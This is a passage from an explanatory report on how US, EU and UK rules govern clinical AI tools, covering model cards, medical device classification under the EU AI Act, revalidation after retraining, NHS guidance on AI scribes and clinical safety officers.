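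Hospitals may get less information from vendors. ASTP/ONC, the federal office that certifies health record software, has proposed a rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, that would remove the requirement for "model cards", which describe how developers built and tested an AI tool. The administration says few clinicians used the cards, HealthDay reports. But the American Hospital Association wants to keep them, and a monitoring team could use them to find out which patients a vendor tested its tool on.

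### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law covers more of these tools. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, explain that software counts as a medical device if it processes data for a medical purpose that concerns individual patients. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa, or a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. A device that an outside body has to assess is also "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Its provider must monitor its performance in real use, keep logs, and let users override or suspend it. A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028, but the EU's medical device regulation already requires surveillance after sale.

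A tool that only drafts administrative text may need only a disclosure that it uses AI. The same model becomes a regulated device when its maker intends it to give advice about a particular patient. The law is unsettled on whether regulators should also consider how a tool foreseeably influences decisions. Khan and Saeed argue that they should, because otherwise a manufacturer could escape the rules by calling its tool merely advisory.

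A hospital also becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, if it gives a general-purpose model a medical purpose, for instance by building its own diagnostic assistant. It would then need technical documents from the model's developer, and Khan and Saeed advise making these a condition of the contract. They read the Act as requiring a new assessment when retraining changes clinically relevant performance, unless the provider planned for the change in the original assessment. In their example, the developer retrains the model behind a triage tool, and the provider returns to the last validated version while it repeats the tests.

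In Great Britain, regulations in force since June 2025 require manufacturers to monitor medical devices after sale and report serious incidents to the regulator, the MHRA. According to NHS England's April 2025 guidance on AI scribes, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, while one that only transcribes speech probably is not. A scribe that counts as administrative software in the United States may therefore be a medical device in Great Britain.

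An NHS safety standard, DCB0160, requires English hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer and to keep a hazard log for as long as they use a health IT system. That officer would be a natural choice to have the authority to stop a tool.
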